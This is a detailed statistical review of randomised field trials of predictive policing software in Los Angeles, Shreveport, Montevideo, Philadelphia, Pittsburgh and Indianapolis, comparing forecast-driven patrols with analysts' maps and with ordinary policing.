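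Some crimes are easy to forecast but hard for patrols to deter. A block of flats with frequent violence between partners will score highly month after month, but a police car outside may not prevent the violence indoors. HunchLab and PredPol both forecast aggravated assault, which includes such cases. Patrols can probably deter thefts from parked cars more easily, but all three kinds of model rank places by the amount of crime forecast there, not by how much of it an officer could stop.

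The accuracy scores also depend on which crimes people report. The Markup cites a federal survey in which only 41% of victims of violence had reported the crime to the police. A model trained and tested on police records can score well while missing crimes that are not in them, and it carries over any bias in how the police gathered those records.

A police commander needs an estimate of how much crime a patrol would prevent in each place, and a forecast of risk is only part of that. A busy corner that officers already pass every few minutes may gain nothing from another visit, while a somewhat quieter car park might gain a lot. Estimating this requires records of where officers went and what happened afterwards, preferably from places chosen at random. The formula Mohler and colleagues tested has no term for the police, so they suggested adding patrol times and locations.

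## Trials that compared the software with crime analysts

Trials in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Montevideo tested whether better forecasts lead to less crime. In each city, both groups of officers had orders to patrol marked places, and random assignment determined whether a forecasting model or the local crime analysts chose those places. Crime did not differ significantly between the two groups in any of the trials, although people usually cite the Los Angeles trial for a 7.4% reduction.

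### Two maps a day in Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues ran their field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department: Foothill from November 2011 to April 2012, North Hollywood from March to September 2012, and Southwest from May 2012 to January 2013. The ETAS model and a crime analyst each placed 20 boxes on a map for every 12-hour shift (in Foothill, one set of 20 covered the whole day). Once both maps were ready, a random number generator picked which one officers would get for the next 24 hours. The maps looked identical apart from the position of the boxes, and officers, supervisors and commanders didn't know there were two kinds. Excluding the days when the analyst was away left 510 days, 249 with the ETAS map and 261 with the analyst's.

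This design compared each division with itself and kept anyone from saving the software's map for a quiet day. In Southwest, only about 9% of the software's and analyst's boxes overlapped, so officers did go to different places depending on the map. The blinding was probably weaker than it sounds, because an attentive officer could have noticed that the software's boxes stayed in place for weeks while the analyst's moved daily.

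Officers had orders to "get in the box" when they had time and could choose their own tactics there. Mohler and colleagues had no detailed record of those tactics, and relied on the times officers logged on the in-car computer when they entered and left a box. Stops averaged 20 minutes, and their lengths followed an exponential curve on which half of all stops end within about 14 minutes. Mohler and colleagues took this pattern as a sign that officers' spare time depended on when the next call came in.

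Officers spent an average of 617 minutes a day in the software's boxes and 552 in the analyst's. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). If anything, it tilts the comparison towards the software, because extra patrol should reduce crime whichever map is better. Individual crews divided their time almost evenly between the two kinds of box, but their totals varied widely. In Southwest, some logged under 1,000 minutes over the whole trial and others nearly 10,000. Ten hours a day is a modest amount of patrol for a whole division. Spread evenly, 617 minutes comes to 31 minutes for each of 20 boxes, or about 15 for each of 40.

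### Where the 7.4% comes from

Mohler and colleagues did not get their headline figure by comparing days with the software's map to days with the analyst's. They fitted a regression of daily crime on patrol time:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu_j + \beta_k X_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$Y_{ij}$ is the number of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles in division $j$ on day $i$, and $X_{ij}$ is the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes that day. $\mu_j$ is the division's expected daily crime with no patrol in the boxes. $\beta_k$ is the change in crime for each extra minute of patrol with map $k$ (the software's or the analyst's), and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error.

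$\beta$ was −0.000978 for the software's map, or about one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol. At 617 minutes a day, that is 0.6 fewer crimes a day and 4.2 a week, close to the 4.3 that Mohler and colleagues report. They estimated that a division with no patrol in the boxes would have 58.17 of these crimes a week, so 4.3 fewer is a 7.4% reduction.

The 7.4% therefore compares patrol in the software's boxes with a hypothetical week in which no officer enters a box. *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts*, an entry on the Inter-American Development Bank's evidence platform, gives the 7.4%, which could easily be mistaken for the software's lead over the analysts because of the title. The slope for the analysts' maps was also negative, at −0.000466, which gives a reduction of about 3.5% for the same 617 minutes.

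### Quiet days and patrol minutes

The map officers received was chosen at random, but the time they spent in its boxes was not. Officers went to the boxes when they had no other work, so they spent more time there on quiet days. Patrols can reduce crime, but crime can also reduce patrol time, because a burglary report takes a car out of its box.

Suppose that patrol has no effect, and that a division has 10 crimes on busy days, when officers spend 400 minutes in the boxes, and 8 on quiet days, when they spend 900. A regression on those days would show four fewer crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol, four times the effect that Mohler and colleagues found. The real bias is probably much smaller, since many victims discover a stolen car or a break-in hours later, and other kinds of call also fill an officer's day. But the effect they found is also small, so even a small bias could matter.

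Seasonal changes in theft could also distort the slope. Patrol time in the boxes rose during the trial in Foothill and Southwest. The regression allows each division its own average crime rate but has no term for the season or the day of the week, so if thefts declined in the same months, the estimated effect of the patrols would include that decline.

Mohler and colleagues argue that because they assigned days at random, patrol time was independent of the type of map. That is right, and it protects a comparison between the maps. It does not make patrol time independent of how busy the day was. Any bias from quiet days should affect both slopes about equally, so the difference between them is the better guide to what the software added:

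$$\frac{9.78 - 4.66}{\sqrt{4.27^2 + 5.13^2}} = \frac{5.12}{6.67} \approx 0.77$$

The top line is the difference between the slopes, in crimes per 10,000 minutes, and the bottom line is its standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference of at least 0.77 standard errors about 44% of the time (p ≈ 0.44).

Mohler and colleagues emphasised that the software's slope was significant (p = 0.02) and the analysts' was not (p = 0.36). Inferring a difference from this contrast is a common statistical mistake, because one estimate can pass the threshold and another miss it without the two differing reliably. They also pointed out that the software's slope was 2.1 times the analysts', which fits the finding that its forecasts were 1.4 to 2.2 times as accurate in the silent tests. The match is suggestive at best, because the errors are so large that the true ratio could be below one or far above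 two.

From the same slopes, they projected that, compared with no patrol, patrolling the software's boxes in every Los Angeles division would save about $17.3 million a year and patrolling the analysts' boxes would save $8.2 million. These sums include victims' losses as well as police and court costs, but don't subtract the cost of the officers' time.

### Crime on software days and analyst days

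The intention-to-treat comparison uses the number of crimes on the days assigned to each map. It avoids the problem with patrol minutes because the maps were assigned to days at random. Mohler and colleagues published these counts but based their argument on the regression.

| Division | Days (software / analyst) | Crimes (software / analyst) | Crimes per day (software / analyst) |
|---|---|---|---|
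| Foothill | 62 / 62 | 346 / 347 | 5.58 / 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 70 / 82 | 611 / 732 | 8.73 / 8.93 |
| Southwest | 117 / 117 | 981 / 986 | 8.38 / 8.43 |

The Southwest analyst figure comes from the silent test of the software, because the table of field results leaves out shifts in which the analyst placed fewer than 20 boxes.

Across the three divisions combined, crime was about 1% lower on software days. If crimes are independent random events, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% less crime to 5% more. That interval includes both zero and the gap of about 4% implied by the two slopes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4% gap, a trial would need roughly 9,500 crimes in each group, nearly five times as many as this one had.

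The deterrent effect of one day's patrols could also have carried over to the next and hidden a difference. Mohler and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of a patrol lasts about two hours, and add that random order exposes both kinds of day equally to any leftover effect. But a leftover effect would still make the two kinds of day more alike and so shrink a real difference. A two-hour limit is also hard to reconcile with their own account of how the patrols work, in which an offender sees an officer, lies low, sees the officer again a few hours later, and may stay deterred well after both visits. For future trials they suggest leaving gap days between the conditions or randomising whole weeks, which would take longer.

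### Too little crime inside the boxes

The 7.4% reduction is also hard to reconcile with where the crimes happened. On days when officers patrolled the software's boxes, 81 of 1,938 target crimes (4.2%) took place inside them. For the analysts' boxes, the figure was 44 of 2,015 (2.2%). The software directed officers to places with more crime than the analysts did, in all three divisions. But even if patrols had stopped every crime in the boxes, they could not have cut the total by 7.4% without also preventing crime elsewhere.

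Southwest allows a more direct check, because the random choice of map also decided whether officers patrolled the software's boxes. Those boxes had 46 crimes on the 117 days when officers had the analyst's map and 38 on the 117 days when they had the software's map. This 17% fall is very close to the 16% average that Braga and Weisburd found for hot spots policing. The share of crime in the analyst's boxes hardly changed, at 2.1% without patrol and 2.2% with it. The difference of eight crimes in the software's boxes could easily be chance, but it is the trial's cleanest estimate of what the patrols did inside the boxes.

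At average patrol levels, the regression implies about 70 fewer crimes in Southwest over the same 117 days. If eight of those were in the boxes, about 62 were outside. The slope is probably too steep, because a reduction almost eight times as large outside the patrolled boxes as inside them is hard to believe, even though some benefit on nearby streets is plausible and many hot spots studies report it.

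If patrol instead cut crime by 16% inside any box and had no effect elsewhere, officers would have prevented about 15 crimes on the software's 249 days and about 8 on the analysts' 261. The gap between the two maps would be about 0.4% of the target crimes, and a trial that counted all the crime in a division would need roughly a million crimes in each group to detect it. The division-wide count would pick up crime that moves elsewhere, which Mohler and colleagues present as an advantage, but around 95% of the crimes they counted took place outside the boxes.

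Five of the paper's seven authors held stock in PredPol when the final version appeared in 2015. The other two worked for the police forces in the study, one as chief of staff in Los Angeles and the other as head of analysis in Kent. These ties are a reason to prefer the randomised comparison to a regression that the researchers chose themselves. They do not make the numbers wrong, and Mohler and colleagues published enough of them for anyone to redo the comparison. CEBCP rates the study "Very Rigorous" and "Effective". The random assignment and blinding support the rating for rigour, but the rating for effectiveness depends on the regression slope.

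The evidence that the software saved labour is firmer. The Los Angeles analysts each spent one and a half to two hours a day placing their boxes. Depending on the division, 8% to 19% of the places they chose had no crime during the trial. A department could get a reasonable daily patrol map from ETAS without using an analyst's time. A simple map of the past year's crime might also work, but nobody tested one in the field.

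### Shreveport's home-made forecast

In Shreveport, Louisiana, the police randomised districts rather than days and built their own forecast. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ) paid for the experiment, and the research institute RAND published an evaluation in 2014. The trial ran for 29 weeks, from 4 June to 21 December 2012. The department chose six of its 13 districts, four with high crime and two with medium crime, and randomly assigned half of each group to use the forecasts while the other half carried on as before. All six had money for overtime patrols against property crime.

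The forecast used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the probability of at least one property crime in a cell 400 feet square over the next month. Three of the seven inputs were counts of property crime in the past six months, in the past 14 days, and in the same month a year earlier. Three more were six-month counts of disorder calls, vandalism and juvenile arrests. The last was whether anyone on probation or parole lived in the cell. Analysts coloured a cell orange if the predicted probability was between 40 and 60%, and red if it was higher.

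These probabilities were far too high. When the analysts tested the model on the second half of 2011, only about a quarter of the red cells had a crime in a given month. The model was better at ranking places, and the orange and red cells together contained 48% of property crimes. The department also tried risk terrain modelling, but its hot spots were larger and officers mostly knew them already.

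In the control districts, officers worked from maps of recent crimes. When a cluster appeared, commanders could send overtime patrols or call in a citywide response unit. Commanders in the forecast districts had to send their overtime patrols to coloured cells and could not use the unit.

The two groups were meant to differ in their maps, but even the maps became more alike. Analysts first ran the model several times a week, then switched to once a month because the coloured cells hardly changed. In August, at officers' request, analysts began adding the latest crimes, emergency calls, police stops and patrol locations to the forecast maps every day. Officers found these maps more useful. From then on, the forecast districts had much the same information about recent crime as the control districts, plus the coloured cells.

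### Shreveport's result and its uncertainty

Property crime fell by about 40 offences per forecast district (11%) and 24 per control district (7%) compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 crimes has a standard error of 53.6, so the results are compatible with anything from about a third less crime in the forecast districts to a quarter more. RAND found no statistical evidence that the programme had reduced crime, and CEBCP classifies the result the same way.

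RAND estimated the trial's statistical power at between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the assumptions, while researchers usually aim for at least 0.80. With three districts in each group and about 50 property crimes per district per month, crime would have had to fall by around 30% for the trial to reach 0.80. Other researchers warned in 2013 that hot spots experiments in mid-sized cities tend to have too little power, and Taylor and Ratcliffe later concluded that the problem was harder to solve than people had thought.

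More districts would have helped, but Shreveport had only 13, and the department judged that its budget and crime levels allowed a trial in six. Randomising days, as in Los Angeles, would have been difficult because each forecast covered a whole month.

### Two commands, two programmes

RAND's researchers interviewed officers, held focus groups and went on five ride-alongs. They found that the forecast districts had run two different programmes. The plan called for commanders to meet monthly and agree on tactics, but the meetings never took place, so each command devised its own tactics.

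Districts A and B shared a command, which used two cars with two officers each. These officers didn't answer routine calls, and had a dedicated sergeant and a detective on call. They stopped people for minor offences, such as walking in the road where there was a pavement, and checked their records. They arrested those with warrants, and could arrest people with serious records for the minor offence. They gave everyone else a polite warning and asked them about local burglaries. After a burglary in a coloured cell, they interviewed the neighbours, which ordinary patrols rarely had time to do. The command picked officers for their skills and judged them on the quality of their arrests rather than the number.

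District C's commander believed that drugs caused the area's property crime. Patrols there used two cars with one officer each. These officers also answered calls, and they concentrated on truants and drug dealing. Any officer who volunteered for the overtime could take part, including officers from other districts who didn't know the area.

Neither command could keep up the effort. Together they used between 1,100 and 1,300 officer hours a month from June to August, but only 410 in September, and never returned to the earlier level. In Districts A and B, holidays, illness and injuries took officers away. In District C, other overtime work was more attractive, and the patrols were short of air-conditioned cars in the Louisiana summer. Nobody gave RAND the programme's success as a reason for the drop in hours.

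Crime in Districts A and B was 35% lower than in their matched control districts over the first four months. District C had slightly more crime than its match, but the difference wasn't significant. In November and December, Districts A and B had more crime than their matches. A supporter of the programme could take this to mean that forecasts work when officers make a serious effort to act on them.

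RAND warned against reading much into the result, with good reason. Its researchers chose the four-month window only after the trial, partly because the data suggested that police hours affected crime a month later. September was one of the months that drove the result, but patrol hours had already fallen sharply by then. The researchers also ran many tests on the same few numbers, and only two differences remained significant after correction for this, both between one forecast district and another. Gaps as wide had appeared between the two groups of districts several times since 2007, before anyone used a forecast.

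Even if the early fall in crime was real, it would be weak evidence that the forecast caused it, because both commands had the same kind of map and crime fell in only one. The tactics, the supervision or the number of hours would be more likely causes. RAND noted that the approach in Districts A and B would work just as well with an ordinary map of past crime. Shown a new forecast map on a ride-along, officers remarked that they already knew where the hot spots were. They valued the programme for better information from residents and better relations with them, and mentioned that people had started waving at patrol cars. District C's commander complained that a forecast covering a whole month wasn't much of a prediction, and that patrols in the coloured cells were ordinary hot spots patrols.

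### What Shreveport's forecasts cost

RAND also estimated that the forecast districts spent about $193,000 on operations against property crime and the control districts about $211,000. Its best estimate of the saving is 9%, with a range of 6 to 10% depending on the assumptions. The figures cover pay and vehicles but exclude the software licences because the department already owned them.

The breakdown makes this saving look doubtful. The forecast districts used 5,233 officer hours and the control districts 5,999. Analysts and clerks spent an estimated 582 extra hours on the forecast maps and records, worth about $17,000. The forecast districts still cost less, mostly because their officers worked fewer overtime hours, and that was largely because commanders couldn't find enough officers. If both groups had worked equal hours, the forecast programme would probably have cost more.

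For its calculation, RAND assumed that the forecast districts would otherwise have spent as much as the control districts did, but it had no overtime records from before the trial to check this. The analysts made each map by hand, and RAND judged that nobody could have kept up the work for much more than six months. A commercial product would have reduced that labour, but Shreveport could not afford the programs it looked at.

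RAND gives three possible explanations for the lack of an effect on crime: the trial was too small, the districts didn't carry out the plan, or the forecasts added too little to an ordinary crime map. NIJ's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2018) accepts that the trial gives little basis for saying whether forecasts work better than hot spots policing. It repeats RAND's advice that researchers running future trials should keep tactics and effort equal in both groups, and should first check how much the two kinds of map differ in where they send officers. That check takes little effort, and if the forecast cells and the analysts' clusters mostly cover the same blocks, there is no point in a field trial.

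### PredPol against local analysts in Montevideo

Uruguay's interior ministry bought a PredPol licence in late 2013, according to the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms. To see whether the American software was worth having, the government compared it with the work of its own analysts in Montevideo. Slides from October 2015, published by the Latin American development bank CAF (2015), list 14 of the city's precincts for PredPol and 12 for the "critical areas" that police analysts picked. Precinct 11 is on both lists, presumably by mistake.

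The evaluators found no statistically significant difference in crime between the two sets of precincts. They concluded that the local analysts were more cost-effective, because the police could get similar results without paying for foreign software.

Randomising whole precincts avoids the carry-over problem in Los Angeles, because a precinct keeps the same kind of map from one day to the next. The Montevideo trial also had about four times as many units as the Shreveport trial, but it could still reliably detect only fairly large effects. The evaluators calculated that it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 to 0.3 standard deviations in the crime rate, using a lenient 10% significance threshold. The average effect of hot spots policing in Braga and colleagues' review was 0.132 standard deviations. The two scales may not match exactly, but a trial this size would probably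 have missed the effect of an ordinary hot spots programme, let alone the difference between two good maps.

The result therefore doesn't show that PredPol and the analysts were equally good, but it does support the ministry's decision, because the trial gave no reason to pay for the more expensive option. The trial is also useful because it tested PredPol outside the United States and Britain, in a country with different crime patterns and police records. Newer forecasting work hasn't settled the question either. Albors Zumel and colleagues, for example, tested their 2025 neural network only on past crimes.

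### Training the officers instead of changing the map

Montevideo's police also ran an experiment in a single precinct, in which the patrol areas were fixed in advance and only the officers differed. For each shift and day, areas were randomly assigned either a specially trained unit or officers without the training.

The trained officers spent 20% more time in their assigned areas. The results held when the evaluators measured presence by officers' radio signals. Robberies were 30% lower in the trained officers' areas than in the others, but only during high-crime shifts. Adjacent areas seemed to benefit too.

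This is a larger effect than any of the three trials found from changing the map, but there are reasons for caution. Robberies fell only in some shifts, and an estimate that reaches significance in just part of the data is often too high. Twenty per cent more patrol time also seems a small increase to produce a 30% fall. The training may have changed what officers did in the areas as well as how long they stayed, and the experiment can't separate the two. The benefits could also have spread into the comparison group, because all the areas lay in one precinct and the same area could have trained officers on one shift and untrained ones on the next. The evaluators acknowledged this risk and said a larger site would have allowed a better design. Such spillover would make the training look less effective than it was, so it can't explain the 30% fall.

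## Trials that sent extra patrols to predicted areas

Trials in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh compared extra patrols in predicted areas with ordinary policing. Philadelphia's best result was 31% less property crime, and Pittsburgh's was 25% less serious violence, but both estimates are based on very few crimes. A trial in Indianapolis compared two kinds of patrol based on forecasts.

### Four ways of using a forecast in Philadelphia

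Ratcliffe and colleagues ran their trial with the Philadelphia police between June 2015 and January 2016. They took HunchLab's forecasts as given and tested how officers should use them. Each day, the software identified three cells of 500 by 500 feet in each district for one eight-hour shift. In five districts, officers heard about the cells at roll-call and could go there when they had time. Another five also assigned a marked car to the cells, usually with two uniformed officers who took no other calls unless a colleague needed help. Five more assigned an unmarked car to the cells, often with plain-clothes officers who could watch for offenders without drawing attention. The last five had no access to the forecasts and carried on as usual.

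The researchers left out two of Philadelphia's 22 police districts, the airport and the one with the least crime, and ranked the other 20 by the seriousness of their crime, their wealth and their racial make-up. They split the ranking into five groups of four similar districts and randomly assigned the districts in each group to the different conditions. The property crime phase ran from 1 June to 29 August 2015, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. After a break for Pope Francis's visit to the city, the researchers randomly assigned the districts again for a violent crime phase, which ran from 1 November to 31 January, from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m.

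The cars had no satellite tracking, so the best record of how much patrol the areas received comes from observers who joined 101 shifts in the marked and unmarked cars. The time when at least half of these cars were in the patrol areas totaled less than four hours of the eight-hour shift. Some crews left to process an arrest, and some cars broke down. Ratcliffe and colleagues counted every crime in the areas during the shift, whether or not a car was there, so their comparison is intention-to-treat. The areas included the ring of cells around each predicted cell.

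| Change in crime compared with control districts | Property phase | Violence phase |
|---|---|---|
| Officers told at roll-call | +11% | +56% |
| Dedicated unmarked car | +13% | +4% |
| Dedicated marked car | −31% | +24% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For the marked car in the property phase, the rate ratio (crime in its areas divided by crime in the control areas) was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 1.78, so the result is compatible with anything from 73% less property crime to 78% more. The paper gives a p-value of 0.208 and labels it two-tailed, but the published estimate and its standard deviation imply a two-tailed value of about 0.44. The published 0.208 is close to the one-sided value.

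The increases in violence probably reflect chance. The predicted areas had only 24 violent crimes in three months across all five control districts, and Ratcliffe and colleagues knew of no theory for why patrols would cause more. The roll-call result is more useful to a police chief because it covers the cheapest way of using the software, which resembles the instruction in Los Angeles to "get in the box" when time allowed. It showed no sign of a benefit, although its interval is as wide as the others.

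Officers suspected that residents had learned to recognise the unmarked cars. If so, the cars should have deterred some offenders, as marked cars do, but crime didn't fall in the areas they patrolled.

### The eight hours after the patrol

Ratcliffe and colleagues also checked whether property crime returned after the marked car left. From 4 p.m. to midnight, property crime was about 40% less likely in the areas the car had patrolled than in the control areas, and the number of crimes was 46% lower. They interpreted this as the patrols' benefit continuing after they ended, though the result was not statistically significant either.

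The estimated effect was larger after the patrol than during it, which is odd because deterrence seems to fade within an hour or two. A simpler explanation is that the five marked-car districts happened to have less crime in their predicted areas at all hours, in which case part of the 31% would also be due to chance.

The result also does not settle whether offenders went elsewhere. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a study that asked more than 130 offenders what they would do if two police cars drove past in a short time. About 63% said they would commit the crime later or somewhere else, and another 23% said they would do nothing more that day.

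### About four crimes per district

The patrol areas in the five control districts had 68 property crimes over the whole phase, or about 14 per district, with district totals ranging from 8 to 22. A 31% cut is about four crimes per district in three months.

In *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, a web summary of the trial, Ratcliffe estimates that putting a marked car in each of 21 districts for one shift every day would prevent 256 property crimes a year, about half a per cent of the city's annual total of some 47,000. This would take 7,665 car shifts, or about 30 for each crime prevented. With two officers per car, that is about 480 officer-hours per crime prevented, without counting any benefit after the shift. The department paid nothing extra for the trial because it took officers and cars from other duties, but those duties may have suffered.

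According to the summary, property crime across whole districts was also 3 to 8% lower in the marked-car districts than in the control districts. Taylor and Ratcliffe found a similar dip on a graph with two curves fitted to two and a half years of weekly crime, one smooth and one that followed short-term changes more closely. During the trial, the second curve fell below the expected range only in the marked-car districts. Taylor and Ratcliffe called the exercise exploratory, and the dip began before the patrols did, which they attributed partly to the smoothing.

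A fall of 3 to 8% would mean roughly 17 to 44 fewer crimes per district over the phase, several times as many as the patrols seem to have prevented in their own areas. As in Los Angeles, it is hard to see how patrols could prevent so much more crime outside their areas than inside them. The original paper's conclusion, that the reductions were probably too small to affect crime across a district, is more believable.

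### The Justice Department's rating

CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's website of programme ratings, classes the Philadelphia experiment as "Ineffective", meaning it is unlikely to achieve its aims. The site reports that marked cars significantly reduced property crime by 46%, and that violence rose significantly in the roll-call districts (by 56%) and the marked-car districts (by 24%).

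The paper doesn't support those claims of significance. It reports p-values of 0.15 and 0.31 for the two increases in violence, and gives the 46% only as an estimate for the eight hours after the property shift. A chief who relied on the website might conclude that patrolling predicted areas causes violence. The overall rating is also too firm. "Unproven" would be more accurate, because a trial with such wide confidence intervals can't show that marked cars don't work.

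### Why more days would not have helped

A *floor effect* occurs when an outcome is already so close to zero that it has little room to fall. In a typical week, about 40% of the Philadelphia patrol areas had no property crime even before any effect of the patrols. In the three predicted cells, excluding the ring around them, the control districts had a property crime on 3.3% of days and the marked-car districts on 1.3%. *Policing Predicted Crime Areas* (Ratcliffe and Taylor, 2025), the public release of the trial's data, lists 450 district-days per condition, so these percentages are 15 days and 6 days. The marked-car figure is 60% lower, but the roll-call districts had about 21 days with a property crime, which shows how much small counts can vary.

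The usual advice is to collect more crimes. Wheeler (2024), in *poisson designs and minimum detectable effects*, gives a simple formula for how precisely a trial can compare two counts, $a$ and $b$:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b}}$$

$SE$ is the standard error of the logarithm of the rate ratio. It depends only on the total counts, so dividing the same crimes into days or hours adds no information.

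If the marked-car areas had 31% fewer crimes than the 68 in the control areas, they had about 47, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.19. The published one is 0.47. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from differences between districts, which the simple formula leaves out. The model puts the variance between districts at 0.46 on the log scale, so a comparison of two groups of five has a standard error of at least

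$$\sqrt{\frac{0.46}{5} + \frac{0.46}{5}} \approx 0.43$$

Combining 0.43 with the 0.19 from the crime counts, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, gives the published standard error of 0.47. Even if the trial had run for years, the standard error would have stayed near 0.43. Adjusting for each district's earlier crime might have reduced it a good deal, but the published model does not include that adjustment.

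In their analysis of alternative designs, Taylor and Ratcliffe estimated the trial's statistical power with a standard formula and by simulating random assignments on the trial's own data. Both methods assumed a 60% cut in the share of days with a crime and used a one-sided test, so power to detect a cut of ordinary size would have been even lower.

| Design | Power by formula | Power by simulation |
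|---|---|---|
| As carried out, 90 days | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 180 days | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 15 marked-car districts and 5 control districts | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 23 districts in each group, as in a city the size of London | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Patrol areas 5 times as large | 0.36 | over 0.99 |
| Patrol areas 10 times as large | 0.63 | over 0.99 |
| Patrol areas 15 times as large | 0.85 | over 0.99 |

Doubling the length of the trial would barely have changed its power, so the Pope's visit does not explain why the power was low. Taylor and Ratcliffe found by simulation that a cut of only 12% would be detectable with 15 times the area. The gain from a larger area depends mostly on two generous assumptions, and they acknowledge the problems with both. They assumed that the share of days with a crime would grow in proportion to the area, although HunchLab had already picked the worst cells in each district.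 They also assumed that one car would have the same percentage effect over the much larger area, although covering 45 cells would leave it less than 11 minutes per cell in a full shift.

### Alternating weeks in Pittsburgh

The Pittsburgh trial dealt with differences between neighbourhoods in another way, by comparing each area with itself over a year, from November 2017 to November 2018. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, divided each of the city's six police zones into halves with similar areas and past violence. Officers received predicted cells in one half one week and in the other half the next, with the starting half chosen at random. The researchers also recorded the predicted cells in the other half each week but didn't show them to the police.

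Every week, officers received 36 cells, each 500 feet square, which together covered 0.5% of the city. Half were *chronic* hot spots with a long record of serious violence, and half were *temporary* ones forecast to have a short-lived rise. Serious violence meant homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, excluding domestic incidents.

Before the trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested ten forecasting methods on three years of violent crime. A count of each cell's violent crimes over the past year was the most accurate method when forecasts were limited to the 1% of the city that police could realistically patrol. It beat several neural networks, and a form of the aftershock model behind PredPol came last. The PredPol tests lacked this comparison with last year's map, although the comparison here concerns violence rather than theft. The researchers used the count to pick the chronic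 hot spots. To pick the temporary ones, they trained a neural network on recent crimes and emergency calls to forecast how far crime in a cell would rise above its usual level.

The chronic cells hardly moved and covered 1.8% of the city over the year, while the temporary cells covered 9%. Fitzpatrick and colleagues considered the wider spread fairer because it gives more neighbourhoods some protection and keeps officers from visiting the same blocks every week.

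Officers patrolled in their spare time between calls and chose whether to walk or drive. They averaged 35.5 minutes per cell per day, short of the 45-minute target. Cells on the police list received 12.9 patrols a week, compared with 1.9 for the hidden cells in the other half. The hidden cells may have received somewhat less attention than they would have without a trial, because the program used about half of patrol officers' spare time. If so, the comparison slightly overstates the benefit.

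| Serious violent crimes over the year | Hidden cells | Patrolled cells | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic hot spots | 80 | 61 | −24% |
| Temporary hot spots | 15 | 10 | −33% |
| All hot spots | 95 | 71 | −25% |

Fitzpatrick and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the overall effect, but a plain comparison of 95 crimes with 71 gives a p-value of about 0.06 and an interval from 45% less crime to 2% more. The regression gives smaller p-values because it includes all 361,719 weekly counts for cells across the city and assumes that they all vary equally. Most of those cells almost never have a violent crime, so their counts vary much less than those in hot spots. The standard error is more than three times as large as the regression's when calculated from the spread that the paper reports for hot spots.

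The paper reports a larger percentage reduction in the temporary hot spots than in the chronic cells. The reduction in the temporary hot spots was five crimes, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about a third of the time. The other 19 of the 24 fewer crimes were in the chronic cells, which any analyst could have chosen by counting the previous year's violence.

Foot patrols appeared to reduce violence, while car patrols had no measurable effect. The evidence for this difference is weak because officers chose how to patrol and probably walked when they had more time. The researchers showed that cells with more patrols didn't usually have more or less violence, but officers may still have walked more in quiet weeks. The planned foot patrols were also longer, at 15 minutes compared with 5 for car patrols.

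In the ring of neighbouring cells, there were 149 serious violent crimes in patrolled weeks and 163 in the others. There was no sign that crime moved to the next block, and the patrols may have slightly reduced it there too. The police recorded only four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols or in the half-hour after them, two for minor drug offences and two after domestic disturbance calls. Department policy was for officers to talk with residents and avoid strict enforcement of minor offences.

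Fitzpatrick and colleagues valued the prevented crimes at $3.4 million and the officers' time at $287,000, a ratio of about 12 to 1. The $3.4 million depends on the estimate that the patrols prevented 24 violent crimes, so it is just as uncertain. The patrols took 7,744 officer-hours, or about 320 for each violent crime prevented, compared with a projected 480 or so for each property crime prevented in Philadelphia.

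### Patrolling for social harm in Indianapolis

Carter, Mohler and colleagues, in *The Indianapolis Harmspot Policing Experiment*, ranked places by more than crime. Their model included vehicle crashes, drug overdoses and suicide attempts, and weighted each type of event by its estimated cost to society. They used an aftershock model for the expected rate of each type of event and calculated a harm score for each grid cell:

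$$SI_g(t) = \sum_{m} c(m)\,\lambda_{g,m}(t)$$

$\lambda_{g,m}(t)$ is the expected rate of event type $m$ in cell $g$ at time $t$, and $c(m)$ is the average cost of one such event. A robbery counted as $21,398, a crash as $7,864 and an overdose as $3,922. A cell with 0.02 expected robberies in the next three hours therefore scores about $428, and one with 0.06 expected crashes scores about $472, so officers would go to the second cell first.

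The trial ran for 100 days from June 2019. Carter and colleagues paired the city's 78 police beats by past harm and randomly picked one beat in each pair to use the harm scores. In the other 39 beats, the same kind of model ranked cells by expected assaults and robberies. In both groups, a web page on the car's computer showed officers three cells per beat, and the cells could change every three hours. Both groups patrolled forecast areas, so the trial did not compare forecast-based patrols with ordinary policing.

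The officers' tasks also differed. In the harm beats, they mostly parked in view at crash sites. They also patrolled on foot with leaflets about the forecasts and handed out information about drug treatment. In the other beats, they mostly drove through, so the trial can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of these activities.

The cells received very little patrol. Officers recorded about 3,100 timed activities in the harm beats and 3,000 in the others, lasting a little over ten minutes on average. This is less than one visit per beat per day, divided among three cells. In Pittsburgh, by comparison, each cell received about 36 minutes of patrol a day.

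Carter and colleagues report that each visit to a harm cell reduced social harm by $38.60, or about $118,000 in total, a benefit they call marginal. The paper's figures imply a p-value of roughly 0.16 for this reduction, or 0.10 when the standard errors account for beats. The published p-value of 0.03 is for the difference between the two groups in the estimated effect of visits, which is larger than $38.60 because visits in the crime beats were associated with about $50 more harm.

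The regression also depends on when officers chose to visit, as the Los Angeles regression did. Carter and colleagues didn't compare total harm between the randomly assigned beats, because the patrolled cells were too small a part of each beat for a difference to show. Their method seems to pick up more than the effect of patrol. In the crime beats, calls about property crime were 62% more frequent in cells during three-hour periods when officers visited. Ten minutes of patrol is unlikely to cause theft, so officers probably went where something was already happening, or came across offences that nobody would otherwise have reported.

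Violent crime calls fell by about 41% in visited harm cells, relative to unvisited ones. Tests for displacement, in neighbouring cells and in the following three hours, showed no clear change in either direction. Use of force didn't change measurably either.

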